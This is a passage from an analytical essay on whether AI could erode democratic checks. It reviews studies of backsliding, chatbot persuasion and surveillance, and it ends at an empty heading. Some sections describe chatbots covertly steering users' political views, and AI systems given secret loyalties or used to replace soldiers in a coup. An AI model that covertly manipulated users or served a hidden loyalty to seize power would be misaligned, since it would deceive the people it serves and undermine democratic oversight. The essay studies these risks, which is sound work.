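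The level of resistance is less believable than the differences between the groups. Sixty per cent of respondents voted at least once to recall a governor from their own side who had done nothing undemocratic. Americans have recalled only two governors, although they often try. Voting for recall in a survey has no real consequences, and Yeung didn't name a rival who would take over. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, such a rival made respondents hesitate.

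Very few experiments address the pace of decline. Yeung describes this one as the first to test how the order of violations affects voters. All six violations were fairly modest. Respondents in an earlier survey had rated them between 50 and 68 on a scale of harm to democracy from 0 to 100. None of these experiments compared a series of small steps with a single act that did the same total damage. Researchers could do this by giving one group Yeung's six violations over fifteen months and another group all six on the same day. If gradual change dulls people's reactions, fewer in the first group should want to remove the governor at the end.

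### Groups in which members affect one another

Respondents in these surveys answer alone, so the surveys can't detect cascades. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) had people interact in 76 groups of five for 25 rounds. Each round, every member received 10 units of money and chose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled.

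If the group always divides the pool equally, each member gains by holding back. When four people contribute 10 and one contributes nothing, the pool of 80 gives everyone 16, and the free rider, who kept 10, ends up with 26. In some groups, members could vote to give the pool only to those who had contributed at least the average. The four contributors would receive 20 each, and the free rider would have only 10. Members could also vote to reward low contributors, vote for equal shares, or abstain. Voting cost 0, 1 or 3 units.

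| Condition | Average contribution | Abstention | Abstainers' return compared with voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no voting | 3.88 | – | – |
| Free voting | 6.99 | 2.4% | −3.48 |
| Voting costs 1 | 6.44 | 26.7% | −0.14 |
| Voting costs 3 | 5.12 | 40.0% | +1.84 |

Voting increased cooperation, but charging people to vote reduced turnout. At a cost of 3, abstainers did better than voters in the same group because they benefited from a rule that others paid to maintain. Those who still voted did not shift towards rewarding low contributors. Participants later reported having voted more often than they had. These results resemble the prediction that procedures outlast their function, since the vote stayed open to everyone while participation declined and members partly overlooked the decline.

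Salahshour and colleagues also looked for two stable states like those in the two-state equation. When voting was free, groups separated fairly clearly by the later rounds into those that mostly voted to reward contributors and those that seldom did. When voting was costly, the evidence for two states was much weaker, and groups drifted towards abstention in different ways. The condition that most discouraged voting therefore looked least like a system with a threshold.

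Even the separation under free voting is weak evidence, because it comes from only 18 groups. People who contributed more in the first round also tended to contribute more later, so some groups may have done better simply because they had more cooperative members. To test for hysteresis, the experimenters would have to introduce a voting cost halfway through and then remove it. If participation stayed low once voting was free again, withdrawal would have become self-sustaining.

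### How piecemeal change divides democracy's defenders

Outside the laboratory, people also have to agree on what they are seeing. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, use the term "regime uncertainty" for doubt and disagreement among democracy's defenders about whether a government threatens the democratic system, and how soon. Cautioners see some violations but no imminent danger, so they rely on ordinary opposition in parliament and the courts. Alarmists see a serious threat and want extraordinary measures, such as general strikes, before it is too late. Strategic alarmists see the same threat but prefer to stay close to normal politics because they doubt that the public would follow them.

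Turkey's 2010 referendum divided people in this way because the government had bundled its changes to the judiciary with popular reforms, such as collective bargaining for civil servants. Cautioners voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Alarmists agreed about the danger but split over how to respond. Some called for a boycott, while many strategic alarmists voted yes despite distrusting the government, hoping to keep it on a moderate course.

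In the United States, Democrats disagreed in March 2025 about whether to block government funding in response to President Trump's actions, and their Senate leader helped Republicans avoid a shutdown. In January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, the party united in threatening a partial shutdown. Somer and McCoy attribute the change to both growing alarm and the shock of the killings. If the shock mattered more, that would support the view that small steps alone rarely unite a leader's opponents, but we can't separate the two effects from one case.

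These examples make regime uncertainty plausible, but they don't measure how much it matters. A better test would compare how opposition parties in the same country responded to ambiguous and unmistakable violations of similar importance.

Somer and McCoy's count of countries, which excludes coups and other rapid declines, also provides evidence about reversal. Of 25 countries that have gradually backslid since 1990, only four had regained their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. This is discouraging for Bermeo's view that gradual decline is easier to reverse. But the standard is strict, six other countries had only recently begun to improve, and the count still listed Hungary as declining four days before voters removed Orbán. Somer and McCoy also give no comparable figure for countries that declined suddenly.

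### From invented candidates to real elections

Experiments with invented candidates isolate the effect of a violation well, but they can't predict an election result. Respondents read about the violation in neutral words and have no reason to doubt it. Real voters may never hear of it, or may hear of it only from a newspaper they distrust. They may also feel attached to a leader they have supported for years. These differences suggest that experiments overstate how much voters punish violations. But a real opposition can repeat the accusation for months and connect it to corruption or rising prices, which a short survey can't reproduce.

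Evidence from real elections is mixed too. Yeung notes that voters in Istanbul punished Erdoğan's party in 2019, but Erdoğan won the presidential election in 2023. Polish voters re-elected President Duda in 2020, then voted out the Law and Justice government three years later. Studies of American politicians who denied the 2020 result also conflict. One that Yeung cites found that election-denying Republicans did worse than others in 2022, while another found that voters rewarded House Republicans for supporting Trump's attempt to overturn the election.

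The small punishment that Graham and Svolik measured could matter more in national elections than in most US House districts. A loss of 3.5 points cuts a candidate's lead by about 7, and only 5 per cent of House districts had a margin that narrow in 2016. But Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 runoff by less than 2 points. In a closely divided country, a leader can lose office because a few voters object, even if nearly all of the leader's supporters stay loyal.

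A government can also lose an election without many of its supporters changing sides. Poland's 2023 election had record turnout, so new voters may have contributed to the result even if, as Jacob found, few voters abandon their own candidate. Supporters who won't vote for the other side may also stay at home. Graham and Svolik found that the more strongly respondents preferred an undemocratic candidate, the more likely they were to abstain. Experiments that offer only a choice between two candidates miss both higher turnout and abstention.

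A backsliding leader's defeat doesn't prove that voters were punishing attacks on democracy. Hungary's opposition campaigned on corruption and the economy as well as institutional reform, so we can't tell from the result which of these mattered most. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same voters before and after a real government weakens a court or an election commission, asking both what they heard about the change and how they plan to vote. If most hadn't heard of it, the problem would be how news reaches voters, which can't be detected in experiments where participants are told about every violation.

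## What AI has been observed to do to democratic checks

The clearest evidence that AI can weaken a check on government comes from China, which isn't a democracy. In democracies, researchers have mostly measured how well chatbots persuade people, and the evidence about officials comes from case histories. Few of these studies follow a democratic institution before and after a government adopts AI, so AI's effect on democratic checks is often harder to observe than the checks themselves.

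### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then prevents further unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which public security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms.

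When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest did, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest more than anticipating it.

It was harder to find out whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might wrongly suggest that it causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police don't control. Some weather makes local unrest more likely on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in China, so they compared how much that weather increased unrest in prefectures with more and less police AI.

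An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, while cameras without AI made no detectable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't clearly reduce unrest, so a local government's general enthusiasm for technology is unlikely to explain the result.

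This is fairly good evidence that AI caused part of the reduction in unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the version with the most controls, the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 2 per cent to one of about 54 per cent. Police also chose where to install the technology, so prefectures with more of it may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Beraja and colleagues don't argue that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

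They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is an early sign of the change Kulveit and colleagues expect, in which a government needs fewer people who might refuse an order. But hiring fewer officers for a year doesn't show that a government can do without them, and the researchers didn't measure whether the remaining officers became more obedient. China also had no competitive national elections, so AI strengthened an existing autocracy there rather than weakening a democracy.

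### Surveillance technology sold abroad

Many other governments have bought similar systems. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies, but not mature democracies, were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest.

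Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also had a larger fall in election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. There was no comparable fall among 45 mature democracies. However, purchases from American firms were associated with a similar but less certain decline, and the same kinds of government also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore suggest that the purchases and the worsening elections both resulted from governments tightening their control. The data aren't enough to tell whether AI also sped up the declines.

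The researchers also found that one of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. A gap at least this wide in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in nine even if the purchases made no difference.

Buying a surveillance system also does not mean that the police can use it well. ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command, reports that Nigeria has spent more than $470 million on Chinese surveillance technology, the most of the eleven African countries examined. That figure does not measure whether the technology prevented protests. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that existing research substantially overstates how far China exports digital repression.

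### Chatbots that openly try to persuade

Elections check a government only if voters can judge it for themselves, and a chatbot that can readily change their opinions could undermine that. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

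Models told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate, so voters might get less reliable information from the more persuasive models.

Tailoring messages to individual voters helped surprisingly little, adding less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Extra training mattered more, raising the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A government can therefore persuade its citizens without secret files on them, but it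 can't easily keep the technology from the opposition.

Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real campaigns. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not carry over to real politics.

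AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade some of 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. These people were more likely to sign than those who chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

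Petitions let citizens put pressure on a government, so a chatbot that gets sympathizers to sign them might strengthen this democratic check. But officials could learn to ignore petitions if they suspect that a machine prompted most of the signatures. The experiments didn't test how officials respond.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Real users mostly ask chatbots about recipes, work and travel. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when a company tries to slip politics into such conversations.

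Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants' chatbots spent the next eight weeks arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

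| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had come across the subject. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics story to every participant's home screen, but 40 per cent of the stealth group still never saw an argument about basic income. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Even if the chatbot had no effect on those who never saw an argument, its effect on the rest was only about 0.06 standard deviations.

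This result is reassuring about a chatbot whose influence has to stay hidden, but less reassuring about one whose owner is willing to make that influence obvious. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed, and Velez and colleagues expect such attempts to drive customers away. A state that controlled the only available chatbot would have less reason to worry about losing users.

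A small effect could also matter in a close election. Support for the payments changed by an estimated one point, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to +3.7 points. If a chatbot moved one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other, the gap would change by two points, slightly more than Lula's winning margin in 2022. But voters usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about basic income, and they don't all use the same chatbot.

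### AI in the elections of 2024 to 2026

AI's effect on an actual election is much harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the campaign without it. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI-made content that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no evidence that they had changed the results. In January 2024, thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary easily, and regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million.

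In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the little-known nationalist Călin Georgescu had won after a surge of support on TikTok. The court cited opaque campaigning that used digital technology and AI, among other violations. Intelligence reports described coordinated accounts promoting Georgescu but didn't establish how many votes they won him. The most visible effect on democratic checks was therefore the annulment. Because it's unknown how much the online campaign mattered, it's unclear whether the annulment protected the election or overrode the voters.

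Chatbots clearly change people's minds in experiments. In the real elections, AI accompanied deception that campaigns already practised, and perhaps made it cheaper, but none of these elections provides a measured case of AI stopping voters from removing a government.

### Officials who follow a score

Governments have used AI more to direct officials than to replace them. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official reviewed each selected claim, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials weren't told why a claim had received a high risk score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay a full year's benefits over a small mistake.

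Parents could appeal, but until 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the strict repayment rule. The official's review and the right of appeal continued to exist but protected few people, which fits the prediction about form and function. However, politicians and officials had written the harsh rules, and judges had upheld them. AI sped up a failure that was already possible by making it quicker to find people to apply the rules to. Other checks eventually worked, as journalists and a few members of parliament exposed what had happened, and the government resigned in January 2021.

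Australia had a similar scandal without any machine learning. From 2016 its welfare agency used a simple formula to estimate people's fortnightly income from their annual tax records, and sent out debt notices that officials had not checked properly. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that the method had no legal basis. The agency didn't appeal, but it kept using the method, so the ruling helped one person and set no precedent. The government abandoned the scheme only after a challenge in the Federal Court in 2019. Automation can weaken an appeal system even when it doesn't involve AI, if a government is willing to ignore tribunal rulings.

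A similar project in Amsterdam ended differently. The city developed a model called Slimme Check ("Smart Check") to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. It tested the model for bias, corrected the bias it found, and tried the model on real applications in 2023. The bias returned in a different form, and the model did no better than caseworkers. So the city dropped it, which was easy partly because the caseworkers were still there.

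In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare this system with five others, including Britain's police facial-recognition vans and Sfera, which Moscow's police have used to detain people on their way to protests. They found the features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected those features to differ greatly between the two. One such feature was that people using the systems often failed to follow the rules for human oversight, which made the oversight ineffective. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices and lower their cost, but doesn't originate them.

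The sample includes only systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, so it can't show how often government AI weakens oversight. Amsterdam also complicates the list because its oversight worked. The city tested a model, published disappointing results and stopped using it.

In 2025, DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to mark contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs for possible cancellation. The model made serious errors, such as greatly overstating what some contracts were worth. The administration had already decided to cut spending and dismiss staff and could have done both without AI, though AI may have helped it do so faster.

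### AI that helps people watch the government

AI has also strengthened checks. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers created Rosie, a program that searched the expense claims of members of the lower house of Congress for unusual spending, such as an implausibly expensive meal. Rosie posted suspicious claims on Twitter, where anyone could look into them. Volunteers reported more than 600 claims to the lower house, and some members paid money back. The claims were already public, but there were too many for a small group to read.

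This example is modest, but the causal link is unusually clear because the volunteers would not have found most of those claims without the program. Rosie could identify strange receipts but had no way to make Congress investigate them.

In Venezuela, journalists faced arrest for reporting on the aftermath of the 2024 presidential election. Several news organizations began presenting their reports through two AI-generated newsreaders, so that no reporter had to appear on screen. This probably protected some journalists and helped them keep publishing, but it did not remove Maduro from office.

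Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, list seven ways AI could help democracy, including greater transparency and wider public debate, but they haven't tested their framework. They stress that none of these benefits is automatic. The two cases support this, because AI made it easier to produce information about those in power, but courts, voters and legislators still had to act on it.

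### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how a government uses AI. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes how the dispute went to court.

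In August a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

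The government's position has some democratic logic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. An army also has good reason to avoid a weapon its supplier might change or restrict. The opposing concern is that Congress has set few specific limits on military AI, so a supplier's conditions may be among the few restrictions in place. If the government can punish a company for seeking such conditions, other suppliers are less likely to seek them. The threat of punishment resembles Trump's orders against law firms, several of which judges also blocked.

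Anthropic's refusal worked somewhat like an official's refusal to carry out an order, but it was easier to get around. The Pentagon could buy from another company, whereas Trump in 2020 couldn't replace Georgia's secretary of state. The dispute was about what the government might do with Claude in the future, so it doesn't show that AI had already weakened a check. The courts were still reviewing the executive's actions, and one ruled against the government.

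### AI's part in the declines so far

None of the research on Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela or the United States attributes the decline mainly to AI. In some cases, AI came too late to be the main cause. Fidesz had rewritten Hungary's constitution by 2013, nearly a decade before the first widely used chatbots. AI was in common use during the American decline of 2025, but members of Congress didn't need AI in order to stop investigating a president from their own party.

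These studies also weren't designed to find a threshold. In their analysis of Chinese protests, Beraja and colleagues assumed that each additional unit of police AI had the same effect on how protest in a prefecture responded to the weather. If facial recognition made little difference until it covered most of a city and then suddenly made protest impossible, their estimate would average the two stages. Hackenburg and colleagues did study how persuasion changes with the size of an AI model. They estimated that ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points, a steady increase with no sign of a jump, but they measured the effect of single conversations, not the condition of a democracy.

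Velez and colleagues came closest to testing whether small effects build up. They surveyed participants about basic income every week, and the difference between the groups stayed near zero in all seven surveys. But eight weeks is a short time, and participants could still read the news, talk to their neighbours and ask a different chatbot.

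## How far the record of backsliding carries over to AI

AI came too late to cause most of the democratic declines that political scientists have studied, so their research bears on AI only by analogy. The analogy holds to the extent that those declines and erosion caused by AI share mechanisms. If democracies decline because ambitious leaders choose steps small enough to get past voters, that tells us little about a decline that no such leader is driving. But if they fail because a check on power depends on people, and nobody can tell beforehand whether those people will act, the same thing could happen when software takes over their jobs.

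### What the two processes share

Democratic backsliding and the erosion of institutions by AI can both proceed by small, lawful steps. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, predicts that people will lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Orbán's later steps were also small and lawful, but he had to justify them, because weakening a court takes something away from the people it protects. Replacing a slow permit office with software, by contrast, may give citizens what they asked for. In the experiments on undemocratic candidates, voters mostly recognized a violation and then forgave it. With AI there may be no violation to recognize, so voters would probably be less alert than those experiments suggest.

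Defenders of democracy might also divide along different lines over AI. In the experiments, loyalty to the party responsible was a large obstacle to defending democracy. If every party automates government offices when it is in power, voters have no special partisan reason to excuse the practice, but opposition parties also have little reason to expose it.

Past institutional decline resembles the erosion AI might cause in that institutions keep their form but lose their function. Venezuela kept its elections and the Dutch welfare system kept its right of appeal after both had stopped protecting people. The resemblance is broad, though, since a court can also lose its function because it has no money or a ten-year backlog. These cases make it plausible that AI could cause this kind of decline, but they don't make AI a more likely cause than any other.

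The record of backsliding carries over to AI best for checks that people rarely use. Nobody knows whether an army would refuse an unlawful order until it receives one, and this is as true after a government buys drones as after it purges officers. Such a check may turn out to be weaker or stronger than it looked, and Hungary's elections proved stronger in April 2026.

### A decline with nobody to vote out

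In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody has to want citizens to lose influence. AI companies, for example, resist regulation simply to protect their profits.

One of the most common ways democracies have recovered is through mistakes by the leader, such as those Indira Gandhi and Rafael Correa made. A drift has no leader to make such mistakes. Voters can replace the government, but the next finance minister will face the same prices for clerks and software.

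On the other hand, a drift has no party behind it to entrench it, as Fidesz entrenched its policies in laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. An agency that bought software to save money may be glad to drop it if it works badly, as Amsterdam's welfare office was. The prediction that reversal will be hard therefore depends on some other obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the obstacle is dependence. It argues that once automated operations set the pace, people need more AI just to keep up, and eventually they can no more switch it off than they can switch off the power grid. Dependence is a plausible source of hysteresis, but a technical one, so the history of packed courts and rewritten constitutions provides no evidence about how strong it would be.

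### Many countries at once

Countries that lost their democracies in the past usually had working democracies nearby. Democratic neighbours reduced the risk of breakdown in Boese and colleagues' data, and foreign pressure seems to have helped many countries recover. If most democracies automate the same functions in the same decade, fewer governments will be able to help.

The rivalry between states that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a reason to expect this. Sienicki and Sienicki add that institutions which depend on the same models could fail together, whereas Turkey's courts weakened independently of Hungary's. The recovery rates described earlier come from countries that mostly declined separately, so they are a poor basis for predicting what would happen if many declined together.

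But widespread adoption needn't have the same effect everywhere. Even within the Netherlands, the tax authority and the city of Amsterdam got very different results when they used models to look for suspicious claims. Rivalry might even produce restraint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country could insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons, since an enemy's officers are less frightening than machines without compassion. Inspectors would find such a promise hard to verify, because an officer who makes decisions looks much the same from outside as one who approves whatever the screen recommends.

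### Recoveries that needed people's cooperation

The most important difference is that past leaders needed the help of people who could refuse it. In the Philippines in February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos tried to claim victory in a fraudulent presidential election. About thirty of the technicians who ran the official computer count walked out, saying the published totals didn't match their own figures. Part of the army then rebelled, crowds surrounded the rebels' camps to protect them, and commanders sent to attack held back. Marcos fled within three weeks of the vote. Refusals by people whose help they needed also stopped Trump, Bolsonaro and Yoon.

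Software could have produced the vote totals in Manila without the technicians. Voters removed Orbán without a strike or a mutiny, but replacing people with software could weaken elections too. An election removes a government only if officials count the votes and the security forces obey the winner. Maduro could reject the 2024 result in Venezuela because the security forces and the courts stayed with him.

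The historical record is least reassuring about AI where recovery relied on soldiers who wouldn't shoot. Those recoveries are evidence that decline can be reversed while governments need soldiers, but not that it can be reversed if AI replaces them.

### Replacing one official in a hundred

The refusal cascade described earlier illustrates the loss. With one official at each threshold from 0 to 99, all 100 refuse an unlawful order. If a system that never refuses replaces the official whose threshold is 10, the ten officials with thresholds from 0 to 9 still refuse. But the next official needs eleven refusals before joining them, so total refusals fall from 100 to 10.

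Suppose a second office has two officials at each threshold from 0 to 49. Replacing one of the two at 10 reduces the number of refusals by only one, because the other still refuses and the chain of refusals continues.

| Office | Officials replaced | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One official at each threshold, 0–99 | None | 100 |
| | The one at 10 | 10 |
| Two officials at each threshold, 0–49 | None | 100 |
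| | One of the two at 10 | 99 |
| | One at every threshold (50 in all) | 50 |
| | One at every threshold, then the other at 10 (51 in all) | 10 |

Before any replacement, the two offices behave identically, so an observer who saw both refuse an order would call them equally safe. But the second has a hidden reserve, a spare official at every threshold, and automation uses it up without any visible change. After 50 replacements, all 50 remaining officials still refuse, so a test at that point would find full resistance. The next replacement cuts refusals from 50 to 10, although nobody's attitude has changed. The example shows both parts of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, lost resilience and a threshold.

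The reserve is smallest at the start of the chain. A government that knew who would refuse first could prevent any refusals in the second office by replacing only the two officials at 0.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such thresholds in a real ministry. Macy and Evtushenko's simulations suggest that in a large office somebody would probably act before their threshold is reached and bridge a gap of one. A loyal human in the same post would also break the chain, as leaders who purge their officials know. AI could make such replacements cheaper and more common, and people might make them for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

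The example may also understate the danger, because the number of refusals doesn't show whether they would stop anything. If one system can do the whole office's work, the work gets done even if 99 others refuse.

Software could strengthen the chain instead. If a system that refuses unlawful orders unprompted replaced the official at 10 in the first office, all 100 would refuse again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises the question of whether military AI could leave room for the human disobedience that it credits with helping to prevent nuclear war. But if copies of one system replaced a hundred officials who each had their own conscience, the copies would probably all refuse or all obey, and whoever could change the system's instructions could change every copy.

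### Gradual adoption and a sudden seizure

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an abrupt alternative in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who seizes a country has always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, perhaps one person, seize power without them. They identify three dangers. A head of government could deploy military and administrative AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone at an AI company could give a system a secret loyalty that remains after the government buys it. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable models could use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into other systems.

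Slow adoption of AI could also prepare the way for an abrupt takeover. An army might automate its logistics, then its surveillance, then its patrols, with the legislature approving every purchase. Democracy scores wouldn't change, because courts would still rule against the government and elections would still be fair. A president facing defeat could then order the automated forces to seize power. The soldiers sent to South Korea's National Assembly in 2024 stopped short of the chamber, but machines might have followed their orders.

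V-Dem would record such a case as a sudden breakdown in a stable democracy, and Brownlee and Miao would count it as a breakdown without earlier backsliding. Both would be right about what their indicators measure. This possibility may also make the decline of the self-coup since the Cold War less reassuring. If leaders gave it up because too many people had to cooperate, automation could make it attractive again.

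Coups and gradual decline call for partly different remedies. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful models for several institutions instead of one. Those measures would do little about a state that gradually becomes less responsive to its citizens without ever giving an unlawful order, though they would preserve some capacity to refuse orders within the chain of command.

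No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI being reliable enough to hold a country as well as seize it. If a plotter could replace only half of the army, the other half could still resist.

### What oil states can and can't show

Oil states are the main historical support for the idea that a government stops listening to its citizens when it no longer needs their taxes. But the evidence that oil harms democracy is less settled than the AI papers imply.

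Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-reliant countries might have been autocratic even without oil. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before oil production began, and found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. When they allowed oil's effect to change around that time, they found harm to democracy in the later period. Their reply is reasonable because the theory concerns the oil money that reaches the government.

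David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), studied autocracies and democracies separately, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Dependence on resource income made autocracies less likely to democratize, but it had no noticeable effect on whether democracies survived. This third result matters more for AI than the first two because the AI claim is about democracies that stop needing their citizens. The oil record gives that claim little support.

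Venezuela illustrates the difficulty, because it held competitive elections for four decades before Chávez even though oil supplied more than half of government revenue for much of that time. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning argues that oil can even stabilize a democracy, because a government with oil money doesn't need to tax the rich heavily, which gives them less reason to back a coup. Norway was a secure democracy when it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily while saving much of the oil income in a public fund. It therefore shows that a democracy can choose to keep depending on its taxpayers, but not what happens when one stops.

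*Position* concludes from the comparison that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Norway's history is consistent with setting the rules early, but a tax on AI has the drawback, described earlier, of making the government less dependent on its citizens.

Even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police, army and ministries. Oil removes only one of the three kinds of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, while AI might remove all three. Because the other two remain in oil states, a weak effect of oil can't refute their argument, and a strong effect wouldn't show what happens when all three disappear.

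### The case for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known reason to doubt the whole scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed under its control. Before a new capability changes an economy, companies have to build products around it, organizations have to rearrange their work and regulators have to catch up. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. Rapid progress in what models can do doesn't by itself refute this, because the argument is about how quickly organizations change.

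This is a strong case when applied to democracy. The United States holds seven or eight presidential elections in thirty years. In that time journalists would expose failures like the Dutch benefits scandal, courts would develop rules for automated decisions, and candidates would campaign against government offices where nobody answers the phone. Much of people's work could become supervising AI, so the state would still need them. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make the related argument that large models are social technologies, closer to markets and bureaucracies than to agents with motives of their own. Societies have lived with both for a long time, often badly, and have learned to regulate them.

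Slow adoption is a good argument against predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker one against gradual disempowerment, which already assumes that the change is slow. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that a gradual start doesn't show AI to be continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity replaced muscle and lamp oil, but a ruler with electricity still needed clerks. The two sides disagree about whether a ruler with AI will need them, and the speed of adoption doesn't settle that question.

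Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organizations to adopt it. They had criminals and hostile states in mind, but an official who wants a list of critics to investigate needn't wait either. They also accept that the resilience they recommend requires many bodies to work together, and that the US government is bad at this after decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. They still have good reason to prefer defences spread across society. A restriction that depends on one chokepoint fails when that chokepoint does, while the second office in the example above survived because it had more than one source of resistance.

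### Would voters and owners allow it?

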